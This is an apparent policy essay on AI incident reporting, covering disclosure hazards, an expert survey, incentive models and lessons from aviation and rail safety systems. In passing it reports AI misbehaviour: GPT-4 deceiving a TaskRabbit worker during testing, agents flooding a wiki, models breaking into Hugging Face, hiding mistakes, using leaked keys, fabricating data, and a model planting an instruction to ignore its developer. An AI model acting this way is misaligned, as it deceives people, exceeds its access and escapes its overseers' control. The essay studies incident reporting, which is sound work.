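One problem is that a report may help spread the capability it warns about. If a company announces that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, it also tells hostile governments that such a model is possible and worth paying for. The paper cites a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. The supporting material is risky too, because someone could use the test questions to train another model in the same dangerous skill, and the technique that brought out the skill in one model might work on similar ones. But other researchers would need much of this material to check the result.

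The other hazard is that reports could increase competition and make developers less careful. Dangerous capabilities often go together with general ability, so rivals may learn from a test result how good an unreleased model is. A rival might then hurry its own release and spend less time on safety, or cut its safety work to catch up if it finds that it is behind.

The authors offer an illustrative policy under which developers would share less about capabilities than about alignment. A developer would promptly tell other developers about unexpected or important alignment problems. It would normally describe the model's training only in outline, and give more detail only when absolutely necessary, particularly if a whole class of methods was causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, it would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds. The authors suggest that developers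 could set these thresholds high, to avoid giving away fine detail, and wait until deployment to share more.

This difference in treatment makes sense. If a developer learns from a competitor that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, it can avoid that training, and it learns little about how capable the competitor's model is. A capability score reveals more about the competitor and may be less help in building a safe model. But if the threshold is high, a company could watch its model approach it for months without telling anyone, which would give the others less time to prepare. They would still learn from the eventual report that the company had a very capable model.

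A government agency that kept the reports confidential would reduce both hazards, because it would not be competing with the companies and could limit who read about a dangerous technique. Shevlane and colleagues allow for this by recommending the emphasis on alignment results "at least for reporting between developers", but they do not work out what a regulator should receive. However, an agency would hold every company's most dangerous findings in one place, so a leak from it would be worse than a leak from any one company. Some governments might also want the capabilities for themselves. Shevlane and colleagues worry that published results could encourage new weapons programmes and digital oppression.

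Evaluating a model can also cause an incident. While testing OpenAI's model GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a research group outside OpenAI, used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as an example of a test affecting the outside world. They warn that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. The developer would then have an actual event to report as well as a test result.

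### One statement, 51 experts

The clearest endorsement of reporting to governments comes from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who worked at GovAI. They asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, defining AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They call these companies "AGI labs", among which they include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 experts and received 51 replies. Respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

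According to one statement, the companies should "report accidents and near misses to appropriate state actors and other AGI labs". It gives an AI incident database as an example of how they could do this. All 51 respondents answered:

| Answer | Score | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 39 | 76.5% |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 10 | 19.6% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 0 | 0% |
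| Somewhat disagree | -1 | 0 | 0% |
| Strongly disagree | -2 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Don't know | none | 1 | 2.0% |

The mean, excluding the respondent who did not know, is (39 × 2 + 10 × 1 − 1 × 2) ÷ 50 = 1.72. The statement ranked tenth out of 50. The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, so respondents approved of nearly all of them, and of incident reporting somewhat more than most.

Respondents were less keen on companies notifying a state actor before they deploy a powerful model, which had a mean score of 0.90. Among company staff, the mean was 0.55, compared with 1.71 for incident reporting. The difference between company staff and other respondents on advance notice was not statistically significant, and notice of a release is not the same as a report of test results. But the figures suggest that support for reporting accidents does not necessarily extend to the pre-release reports that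 Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

The result depends on whom the authors asked. They chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs. No respondent said they worked in government, although three preferred not to name a sector. The authors suggest that future surveys include specialists from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who would know more about running a reporting system.

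The survey is good evidence that prominent people in a small field favoured reporting, including many at the companies that would have to do it. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed with the statement, 49 of the 92 invited, or 53%, would still have agreed. The survey cannot show what regulators, injured patients or AI researchers in general thought, because its authors did not set out to sample them.

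The wording is a greater limitation. Someone can strongly agree with the statement whether they want companies to add their accidents to a volunteer database or want a law with heavy fines. Anyone who thinks companies should report accidents to the government but not to rival companies has to give a single answer covering both. The statement also does not specify which state actor should receive the reports, how serious an accident must be to be reported, or whether near misses should be treated like injuries.

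Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey, and they did not ask people for their reasons. They consider the broad agreement a useful foundation on which others can build more exact rules. In their simple model of how rules develop, companies first experiment, best practices emerge from the experiments, standards bodies draw on those practices, and governments turn the standards into law. The survey's main purpose was to help best practices emerge. Legislation comes later, as in the 2020 report, although Schuett and colleagues note that the steps often overlap in practice.

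When asked for further ideas, one respondent proposed that companies coordinate on best practices for incident reporting, which suggests that these were not yet settled. Another proposed that companies publicly predict how often harmful incidents would occur. Outsiders could then question a company that reported far fewer incidents than it had predicted.

The survey supports official reporting in a general way, because it lists state actors as recipients. But it fits badly with the idea that experts wanted an official system because independent databases had failed. Schuett and colleagues name the AI Incident Database, which is independent, as a possible channel when they discuss this statement.

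### Schuett's article on the AI Act

Wei and Heim cite "Schuett 2023", not the survey, for their claim about official systems. Their reference list identifies this as the 2023 law journal version of *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Jonas Schuett wrote it alone, about Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk through a process that they repeat and update. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73 of the final text.

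Schuett names three contributions: interpreting Article 9 to help companies comply with it, suggesting amendments, and providing material for European standards on risk management. None is a proposal for a body that would receive incident reports. One of his amendments would make companies evaluate whether their risk management works, and a company's incident records would be useful evidence for that. But this would be an internal use of those records, not an official or centralised reporting system.

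Wei and Heim do count the article among 54 works that discuss an existing or proposed reporting system, so they presumably saw a connection, perhaps through the Act's own reporting duty. They may instead have meant to cite the survey, which Heim co-authored. Their main text includes the survey in a list of works that support incident reporting in general, but a similar list in the appendix has the single-author article in its place. They may also have meant to cite the 2020 Brundage report rather than the OpenAI post, since the report discusses incidents far more.

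### Who would report what to whom

Other works did ask for official systems. In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET asked the US government to consider creating a repository for AI accident reports, with confidentiality for commercial secrets or even compulsory disclosure of some accidents. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that the government require certain incident reports, many of which could remain confidential within a regulatory body. These works support Wei and Heim's claim about the literature better than the citations they chose. However, their appendix lists Muehlhauser's proposal among the voluntary ones.

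The proposals are hard to sum up accurately in one sentence, partly because few are specific. Wei and Heim checked 30 academic and policy articles against the seven design choices in their framework, and only three articles discussed all seven. Eighteen did not address whether reporting should be mandatory, and 13 did not specify who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both.

The table compares the five texts that describe some form of sharing or reporting. It leaves out Schuett's AI Act article, whose main proposals concern risk management inside companies.

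| Text | Who reports | What | To whom | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | AI developers | Undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm | A neutral third party, a shared database or the public | May eventually require or encourage reporting |
| Avin and co-authors, 2021 | AI developers | Incidents after release | A trusted third party, at least at first | Could make sharing compulsory |
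| OpenAI post, 2022 | OpenAI | Statistics on safety incidents | Apparently researchers and the public | None mentioned |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Developers of the most capable models | Worrying or noteworthy test results, possibly before release | Other developers, third parties or regulators | Could set up a formal process and list risky training methods |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | AGI labs | Accidents and near misses | State actors and other labs, possibly through an incident database | Receives reports, with or without a legal duty |

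## Why not rely on companies to share incidents voluntarily?

Most early proposals let companies decide what to share. People who want a larger role for government usually argue from three premises. First, companies hold information about incidents that nobody else has. Second, a company that reports an incident bears the disadvantages of doing so, while most of the benefits go to others. Third, only a government can compel companies to report, protect those that do, and coordinate a response across sectors. The first premise is well documented. The second is plausible, but nobody has measured either the disadvantages or the benefits for AI. The third is only partly true.

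### What companies know

In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. At the time, the leaders were dealing with a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had treated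 the wiki incident as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend), similar to other cases it had already shared.

Outsiders discovered the wiki posts because the agents had left traces on a public website. Some of the six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September left no such traces. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it wrote of its earlier work, including one to ignore messages from its developer. The company found 27 affected summaries (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could have found them.

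Regulators have the same difficulty. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has warned publicly that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, although the company had not published the internal studies behind the warning. The paper also notes that listed companies tend to describe AI risks to investors in general terms, without technical detail.

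Developers do not know about every incident either, so a reporting duty that fell only on them would leave out many near misses like the one the hospital pharmacist caught.

### Who pays and who benefits

An example with invented numbers illustrates the second premise. Suppose ten companies sell prescribing assistants and one of them discovers the decimal fault. Reporting it would cost that company 5 units in staff time, bad publicity and legal risk. Each of its nine rivals would gain 1 unit by avoiding the same fault, and the public would gain 6, for a total benefit of 15. But the company that reports gains nothing, because it already knows about the fault. If it considers only its own interests, it will stay silent, and society will lose a net benefit of 10.

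The companies may all end up worse off as a result. Suppose each of the ten has one such incident a year:

| What the companies do | Result for each company that reports | Result for each company that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten report | 9 − 5 = 4 | – |
| Nine report | 8 − 5 = 3 | 9 |
| One reports | −5 | 1 |
| None reports | – | 0 |

Voluntary reporting is what economists call a collective action problem. Each company would gain 4 units if they all reported. But a company does 5 units better by staying silent, whatever the others do, so none of them reports and they all get 0.

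A legal duty solves the problem only if breaking it is expensive enough. Suppose the authorities discover 20% of unreported incidents. A penalty of 25 then costs a silent company 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average, which equals the cost of reporting, and any smaller penalty makes silence the cheaper choice. If a promise of confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting from 5 to 2, a penalty of 10 is enough. (These sums ignore the bad publicity that discovery would bring, which would itself discourage silence.)

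The penalty needed also depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Outsiders rarely hear about near misses. If they discovered only 1% of them, the penalty would have to reach 500, or 200 with confidentiality. Few legislators would impose that for an error that hurt nobody, so the threat of penalties is a poor way to get companies to report near misses.

Companies could also try to solve the problem without a government, through an industry association that shares reports only with members that contribute their own. A company that didn't report would then lose the 9 units it gets from other companies' reports, so reporting would leave it 4 units better off than staying out. But the association could not easily tell a member that had no incidents from one that hid them. Its members would also have little reason to consider the 6 units that go to the public, so they might not share a report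 that would help patients but not other members.

A company that reports its incidents probably does gain something. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. If he is right, careful companies would benefit from a system in which every company reports, but would benefit much less from reporting alone.

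### Warnings that help competitors

Reporting an incident can also help a company's competitors if it reveals how capable a model is. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that such a model existed. Shevlane and colleagues had already raised this problem in general terms, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses it mathematically.

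In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also leads a rival to suspect that the laboratory has made an important advance, and the rival may then speed up its own research. A laboratory that really has made an advance loses more if the rival speeds up, so it is less likely to warn. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of an advance than it otherwise would. Under many conditions, the rival speeds up after some warnings and ignores others.

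Ding then asks what happens if someone pays laboratories to issue warnings. The table illustrates the result by putting invented numbers into Ding's formulas. In this example, half of the laboratories with a dangerous finding have made an advance. A warning is worth 7 units to a laboratory before costs, and preparing one costs between 0 and 20. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory with an advance loses 6 units and a laboratory without one loses 2. The rival finds it worthwhile to speed up if the chance that the laboratory has made an advance is at least 40%. The reward for issuing a warning is 3.5 units.

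| | No reward | Reward of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with an advance that issue a warning | 20% | 30% |
| Other laboratories that issue a warning | 30% | 45% |
| Share of warnings that come from laboratories with an advance | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up | 12.5% | 28% |

The reward increases the number of warnings by 50%, but the rival speeds up more than twice as often. An official who looked only at the warnings might miss this, because the share coming from advanced laboratories would stay the same. A penalty for silence would presumably have a similar effect, since it also makes warning more attractive than staying quiet.

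A confidential channel helps in this model because it can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. This is a good reason to let companies report some findings privately, although the recipient doesn't have to be a government.

Ding's results also partly support voluntary warnings. If a laboratory's only reason to warn others is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, it will warn them only when the benefit of better defences outweighs the danger of a faster race. Voluntary warnings then reduce the overall risk of accidents, but outside rewards can undo this.

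This argument is theoretical, and it is unclear how strong the effect is in practice. Ding accepts that it cannot be known from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. Still, there is some evidence that companies react to news of rivals' progress. OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

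### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

McGregor thinks liability law is the main reason companies do not share incidents. People who sue a company for damages have to show that they were harmed, and an incident report is a record of harm. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The honest, detailed account that engineers need most would also be the most useful to the injured person's lawyers, so the better a company understands a failure, the more reason it has not to write it down.

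McGregor expects legal pressure on companies to grow. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Courts may also treat AI systems, like social media platforms, as products that can be defective. For now, many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the purposes of incident reports without describing anything as harm.

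His account rests on legal reasoning and conversations with companies and governments, and he gives no figures for how often lawyers stop an engineer from recording an incident. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports similar behaviour in cyber insurance. Insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit their liability, and they bury investigation findings that might prove negligence.

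Others disagree about whether an official system would make this problem worse. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, who thinks that reporting could lead to lawsuits and that a policy with this effect would be unlikely to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, disagrees. She argues that a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and that its record of reporting incidents and making improvements would be evidence of this.

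An incident report could help or hurt a company in court, depending on what the company did next. A developer would willingly show a jury its report if it had fixed the decimal fault within a week, but not if it had left the fault in place for six months. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to deter companies from sharing the reports that regulators would most want to see.

### What a government could add

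Private organisations can do some of what the third premise reserves for governments. A hospital's contract can require a supplier to report faults, and an insurer can require prompt notice as a condition of cover. But a contract with one hospital doesn't oblige the supplier to report faults to another that buys the same assistant. Only a law can require every developer to report, including those whose customers are too small to bargain.

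Coordination does not always need a government agency. After a computer worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate the response to software vulnerabilities. The university still runs the centre with federal money, and Gailmard and colleagues describe it as a precedent for AI. This arrangement suggests that a government can pay for coordination and leave the work to others.

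The case for a central government role is stronger when an incident crosses sectors. Suppose the model behind the prescribing assistant also calculates chemical doses for a waterworks. The hospital might tell a health regulator about the decimal fault, but that regulator would have no particular reason to warn the waterworks.

This is one of the functions that Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting* (2024), sets out for a British system. His paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, starts from the UK's policy of having existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. A reporting system would support this policy in three ways:

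- monitoring how AI causes safety risks in actual use, so that the government can change how it regulates and uses AI
- coordinating the response to major incidents, then investigating their causes and passing the lessons to other sectors
- finding early signs of larger harms, for the bodies that assess AI risks for the government

Some British regulators would receive some reports anyway, but Shaffer Shane thinks they would probably miss the new kinds of harm that the most advanced models could cause. He lists four types of incident that might not reach the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

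- failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists

As first steps, he proposes that the government create a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending an existing standard under which public bodies publish details of their algorithms. It would also ask regulators and other experts where the worst gaps are, and the department would build up the staff and skills to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. None of these steps would require private companies to report anything. In a September 2025 report, the centre went further and called for AI companies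 to be required to report serious incidents to the government, according to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

The fullest American statement of the case for official reporting is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report uses the medical term "adverse event reporting", and its argument depends more on the difficulty of predicting harms than on companies' incentives. A regulator cannot list every way a general-purpose model might cause harm, but it can learn about new kinds of harm if developers and users report what goes wrong.

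Bommasani and colleagues expect three other benefits. Companies might fix problems before they lead to expensive accidents or recalls. Government and industry could share information quickly and in a standard form. The system would also be relatively cheap, because companies would report only when something had happened. The claim about cost is the least secure. They themselves cite an estimate that reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits would probably be far greater.

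One proposal would require developers to report incidents and let users do so voluntarily. The system would begin with a small, tightly defined set of harms, which officials would review regularly. Such a narrow set could miss the unforeseen harms that the system is also meant to discover, so finding them would depend largely on the reviews and on what users chose to report. Reports would go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field, which would use their existing powers where possible. California has since passed a law that requires some reports.

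They also suggest that a developer might be exempt from the reporting duty if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. This could weaken the system, because incident reports are especially useful for finding faults that testing missed, and a good set of tests could easily miss the decimal fault.

### Protecting those who report

If companies do not report incidents because they fear publicity and lawsuits, a government can try to reduce those risks. The simplest way is to keep reports confidential. The Californian proposal would allow this to protect commercial secrets, and agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers. The agency would still know who had reported, so it could ask questions and check that companies were obeying the law. However, a hospital choosing a prescribing assistant, for example, would not learn which supplier's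 product had failed.

Removing names before anyone in government sees them gives more protection, but suits only voluntary reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends an easy way to send anonymous reports to a government-run database. In return, industry would receive analyses of trends and advice on good practice.

Neither protection necessarily keeps a document out of court. To ensure that, a legislature would have to limit the use of reports in lawsuits. Such a limit would most directly address the reason McGregor gives.

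Such limits have precedents, but few cover companies reporting on their own products. Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems, including the AI Incident Database. Four protect at least some reporters from civil liability, including aviation's confidential system. The two that cover drugs and medical devices protect healthcare providers who report voluntarily, but not manufacturers, which are required to report. Only the vaccine system is listed as protecting manufacturers. All 11 give the public some access to data, if only in anonymous or summary form, so protecting reporters does not require complete secrecy.

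The main objection to these protections is that they can shield wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer warned that the assistant sometimes misplaced decimal points, but a manager released it anyway. If the company described this in a protected report, the injured patient might lose the best evidence of negligence.

A conditional safe harbour is meant to prevent this. In the version that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes, an organisation can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify. Gailmard and colleagues would also exclude wilful negligence and misconduct.

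These exceptions protect victims, but they also make the promise less certain. In the invented example, protection cuts the cost of reporting from 5 to 2. If the company's lawyers see a 30% chance that a court will later apply an exception, at a cost of 12, the expected cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5, the same as without protection.

A law could instead protect only the report and leave the underlying evidence open to the courts. The patient's lawyers could not use what the company had told the agency, but they could still demand the company's test results and question the engineer. This seems fairer to victims, but it would do little about the problem McGregor describes, because a company would still have a reason not to create detailed internal records.

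McGregor has two more cautious suggestions. Companies should have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Governments should begin with security incidents, where they have established practices and face less political opposition. The first suggestion could make one company's assistant safer, but its nine rivals would not learn of the fault. A system for security incidents would not cover the decimal fault, because it did not involve an attack.

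### The case for voluntary sharing

OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 are good evidence that a company can be candid without a legal duty to be. They described models that tried to conceal mistakes, used access keys that other people had leaked online, and made up earnings data. Most of these cases harmed nobody, and a company worried about its reputation could easily have kept them to itself.

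OpenAI also adopted a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and those who are overruled can appeal to senior management. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the release of details.

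On paper, the voluntary procedure is about as fast as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. The code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A clearer advantage of the voluntary procedure is that it makes information public, whereas reports under the code go to the authorities. It also covers odd behaviour that legislators did not anticipate. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either of the code's categories.

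But OpenAI announced the procedure less than two weeks after outsiders exposed the wiki incident, and while state officials were asking questions about Hugging Face, so it is hard to know what the company would have done without pressure. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, although *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the last six months. OpenAI also decides for itself which cases qualify and how much investigation they need. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework existed, and hoped its work would inform shared standards and regulation.

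Other companies may promise less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of companies' commitments, found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. The company said only that it would aim to share relevant information with governments if a model reached a capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

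Mandates also have weaknesses. Thierer warns that they sometimes produce little useful information, and would prefer a narrow focus on critical incidents. Gailmard and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Californian report, expect limited or superficial compliance if companies see no benefit in reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when required to. But voluntary systems also suffer from underreporting, and these examples do not show which approach would bring in more useful reports about AI.

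A government could also run a reporting system without making anyone use it. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask where an AI laboratory or a whistleblower would go today to report a dangerous new capability. They want Congress to set up a voluntary national hub that would pass such reports to the federal government. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes the same hub, open to developers, researchers and people harmed by AI.

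Such a hub could offer confidentiality and coordinate a response, but it could not penalise companies for failing to report. In the invented example, the developer would still lose 2 units per report with confidentiality. The hub would have to offer benefits worth at least that much for each report, perhaps early warnings or technical help available only to companies that report incidents.

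## What does the experience of other industries show?

Official reporting of AI incidents is too new to have much of a track record, but other industries have decades of experience with voluntary and mandatory systems. Wei and Heim reviewed nine of these industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They started from a set of key articles and looked for safety-critical industries with robust reporting. They then took their list of seven design choices from the literature, picked reporting systems from each industry and sorted them by those choices. They found that eight of the nine industries use other systems besides independent databases.

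Wei and Heim's review supports official AI reporting less than it seems to, because they chose industries that already had well-developed reporting. An industry that had tried official reporting and given it up, or had become safe without it, was unlikely to be included. The review also describes how reporting systems work more than what they achieve. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and that other policies might serve learning or accountability better.

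Most of the evidence from other industries is about how many reports a system collects and who sends them. Much less of it is about whether the system reduces harm, and a system can collect many reports without preventing any injuries.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots and others to report hazards and mistakes. But it recognised that its power to punish them would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore agreed to pay for the system and have it run by NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. Operations began on 15 April 1976, according to *CALLBACK*, the system's NASA newsletter.

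Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and starts to descend too early, and an air traffic controller notices in time. The pilot sends NASA an account of the incident. Analysts there remove identifying details, label the account so that researchers can search for similar ones, and add it to a public database. They do not check whether the account is true. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, their job is to pass information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. NASA also shares lessons with the industry through its newsletter and research studies, so that if several pilots have misread the same chart, someone can redraw it.

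With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use such a report to take enforcement action. This gives pilots a reason to write one, which the company in the earlier hypothetical example lacked. Wei and Heim also credit the system's success to the FAA involving the industry early in the design.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 2,068,784, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that the average had risen to about 11,000 a month by 2025.

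This growth is hard to interpret, for much the same reasons as a count of database entries. NASA called the 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a different aviation programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation warned that employees might be taking part less. Both interpretations are reasonable, so the number of reports cannot serve as a measure of safety, because it can change with people's willingness to report.

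The share of events that people report would be more informative, but researchers can seldom estimate it. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one. A bird strike is easy to notice and is rarely the pilot's fault, so the share is probably lower for mistakes that only the person who made them knows about.

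Wei and Heim call the system a gold standard for voluntary reporting. They say it regularly produces warnings about hazards and has uncovered information that no other source had. This is good evidence of learning, but they give no estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the trend alone cannot show how much the reports contributed.

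### Why most railways stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, tried to copy the aviation system. It began piloting the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 and made it a full programme in 2014. NASA receives these reports too. A train driver who has missed a temporary speed limit, for example, can report it, usually within three working days. NASA may call back for details, then removes anything that could identify the driver and destroys the original report.

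Unlike in aviation, NASA then sends the account to a team of managers, union representatives and federal inspectors at the driver's own railway. The team looks for the underlying cause and recommends changes, and the managers decide which ones to make. The driver gets protection from company discipline and federal enforcement if the event meets certain conditions. Events involving injuries, deliberate violations or releases of hazardous material, for example, do not qualify.

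By August 2022, only 23 of the nearly 800 American railways had joined the close call system, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. But the members included several large passenger railways, so together they employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 eligible workers, or 23%. None of the seven largest freight companies, which earned about 95% of the industry's freight revenue, took part.

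Some railways that stayed out of the voluntary safety program told GAO that they had similar systems, and some worried about confidentiality. After a derailment in Ohio released toxic gases in early 2023, the industry promised to do better. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), an insurance news site, reported that none of the largest freight companies had joined two and a half years later, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern were running trials. A federal working group on increasing participation had disbanded, according to *Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*.

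The most important difference between the two systems may be that the railway system needs the consent of each company's management as well as the trust of individual workers. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval, but a railway worker can do so only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator and any unions. NASA says that each railway's agreement sets its own conditions for protection.

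Railways also have a legal problem similar to the one McGregor describes in AI. Injured railway workers in the United States can claim compensation only by proving that the company was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, point out that this gives both sides a financial reason to blame each other, which makes it hard to discuss openly what went wrong.

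GAO found that the two agencies shared safety trends and success stories with members of the system, but told the wider industry little about the trends and nothing about the successes. Companies outside the system therefore had little chance to learn from it or to see why it might be worth joining.

### What a legal duty adds

Dixon and Frase (2024) conclude in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They also note that, in cybersecurity, the US government has moved from relying on standards towards mandatory reporting in selected fields.

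Medical products show how much a regulator's information can depend on a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015) that device manufacturers, acting under legal requirements, file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Other people can report too, but they may not think to. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim also cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. The poll was about products in general, but a nurse with a faulty infusion pump might well call the supplier first too, and a duty on the manufacturer then brings the complaint to the regulator.

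However, the 90% is manufacturers' share of the reports received, and it does not measure how many failures went unreported. If the database held 100 reports about a pump, manufacturers would have filed about 90 of them whether the pump had failed 110 times or 10,000 times. Some manufacturers would presumably report even without the law, so fewer than nine-tenths of the reports would disappear if it were repealed.

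Companies can also exploit a vague duty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects, but its rules were once unclear about which documents counted. According to a 2005 study by Pecht and colleagues, summarised by Wei and Heim, manufacturers under NHTSA investigation denied any defects, answered requests in misleading and confusing language, and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for exactly the problems NHTSA had identified.

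These cases do not show how common such evasion was, but it is easy to imagine in AI. The developer of the prescribing assistant could argue that the misplaced decimal point was the kind of ordinary drafting error the hospital had agreed to check for, not a safety defect. A regulator could counter this argument more easily if the law listed a tenfold dosing error as a reportable event, although no list can cover every failure of a general-purpose model.

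### Does reporting reduce harm?

The railway evaluation and research on data breaches both looked at harm itself.

Ranney and colleagues followed the railway reporting system at four pilot sites, two freight and two passenger, for five years each. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites after the system was introduced, though not every fall was statistically significant. At one site, injuries fell by 18% during periods when workers used the system heavily. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two sites, and safety culture improved at all four. The evaluators also found that having detailed reports was more useful than having many reports for working out what to change, which is another reason not to judge a system by how many reports it receives.

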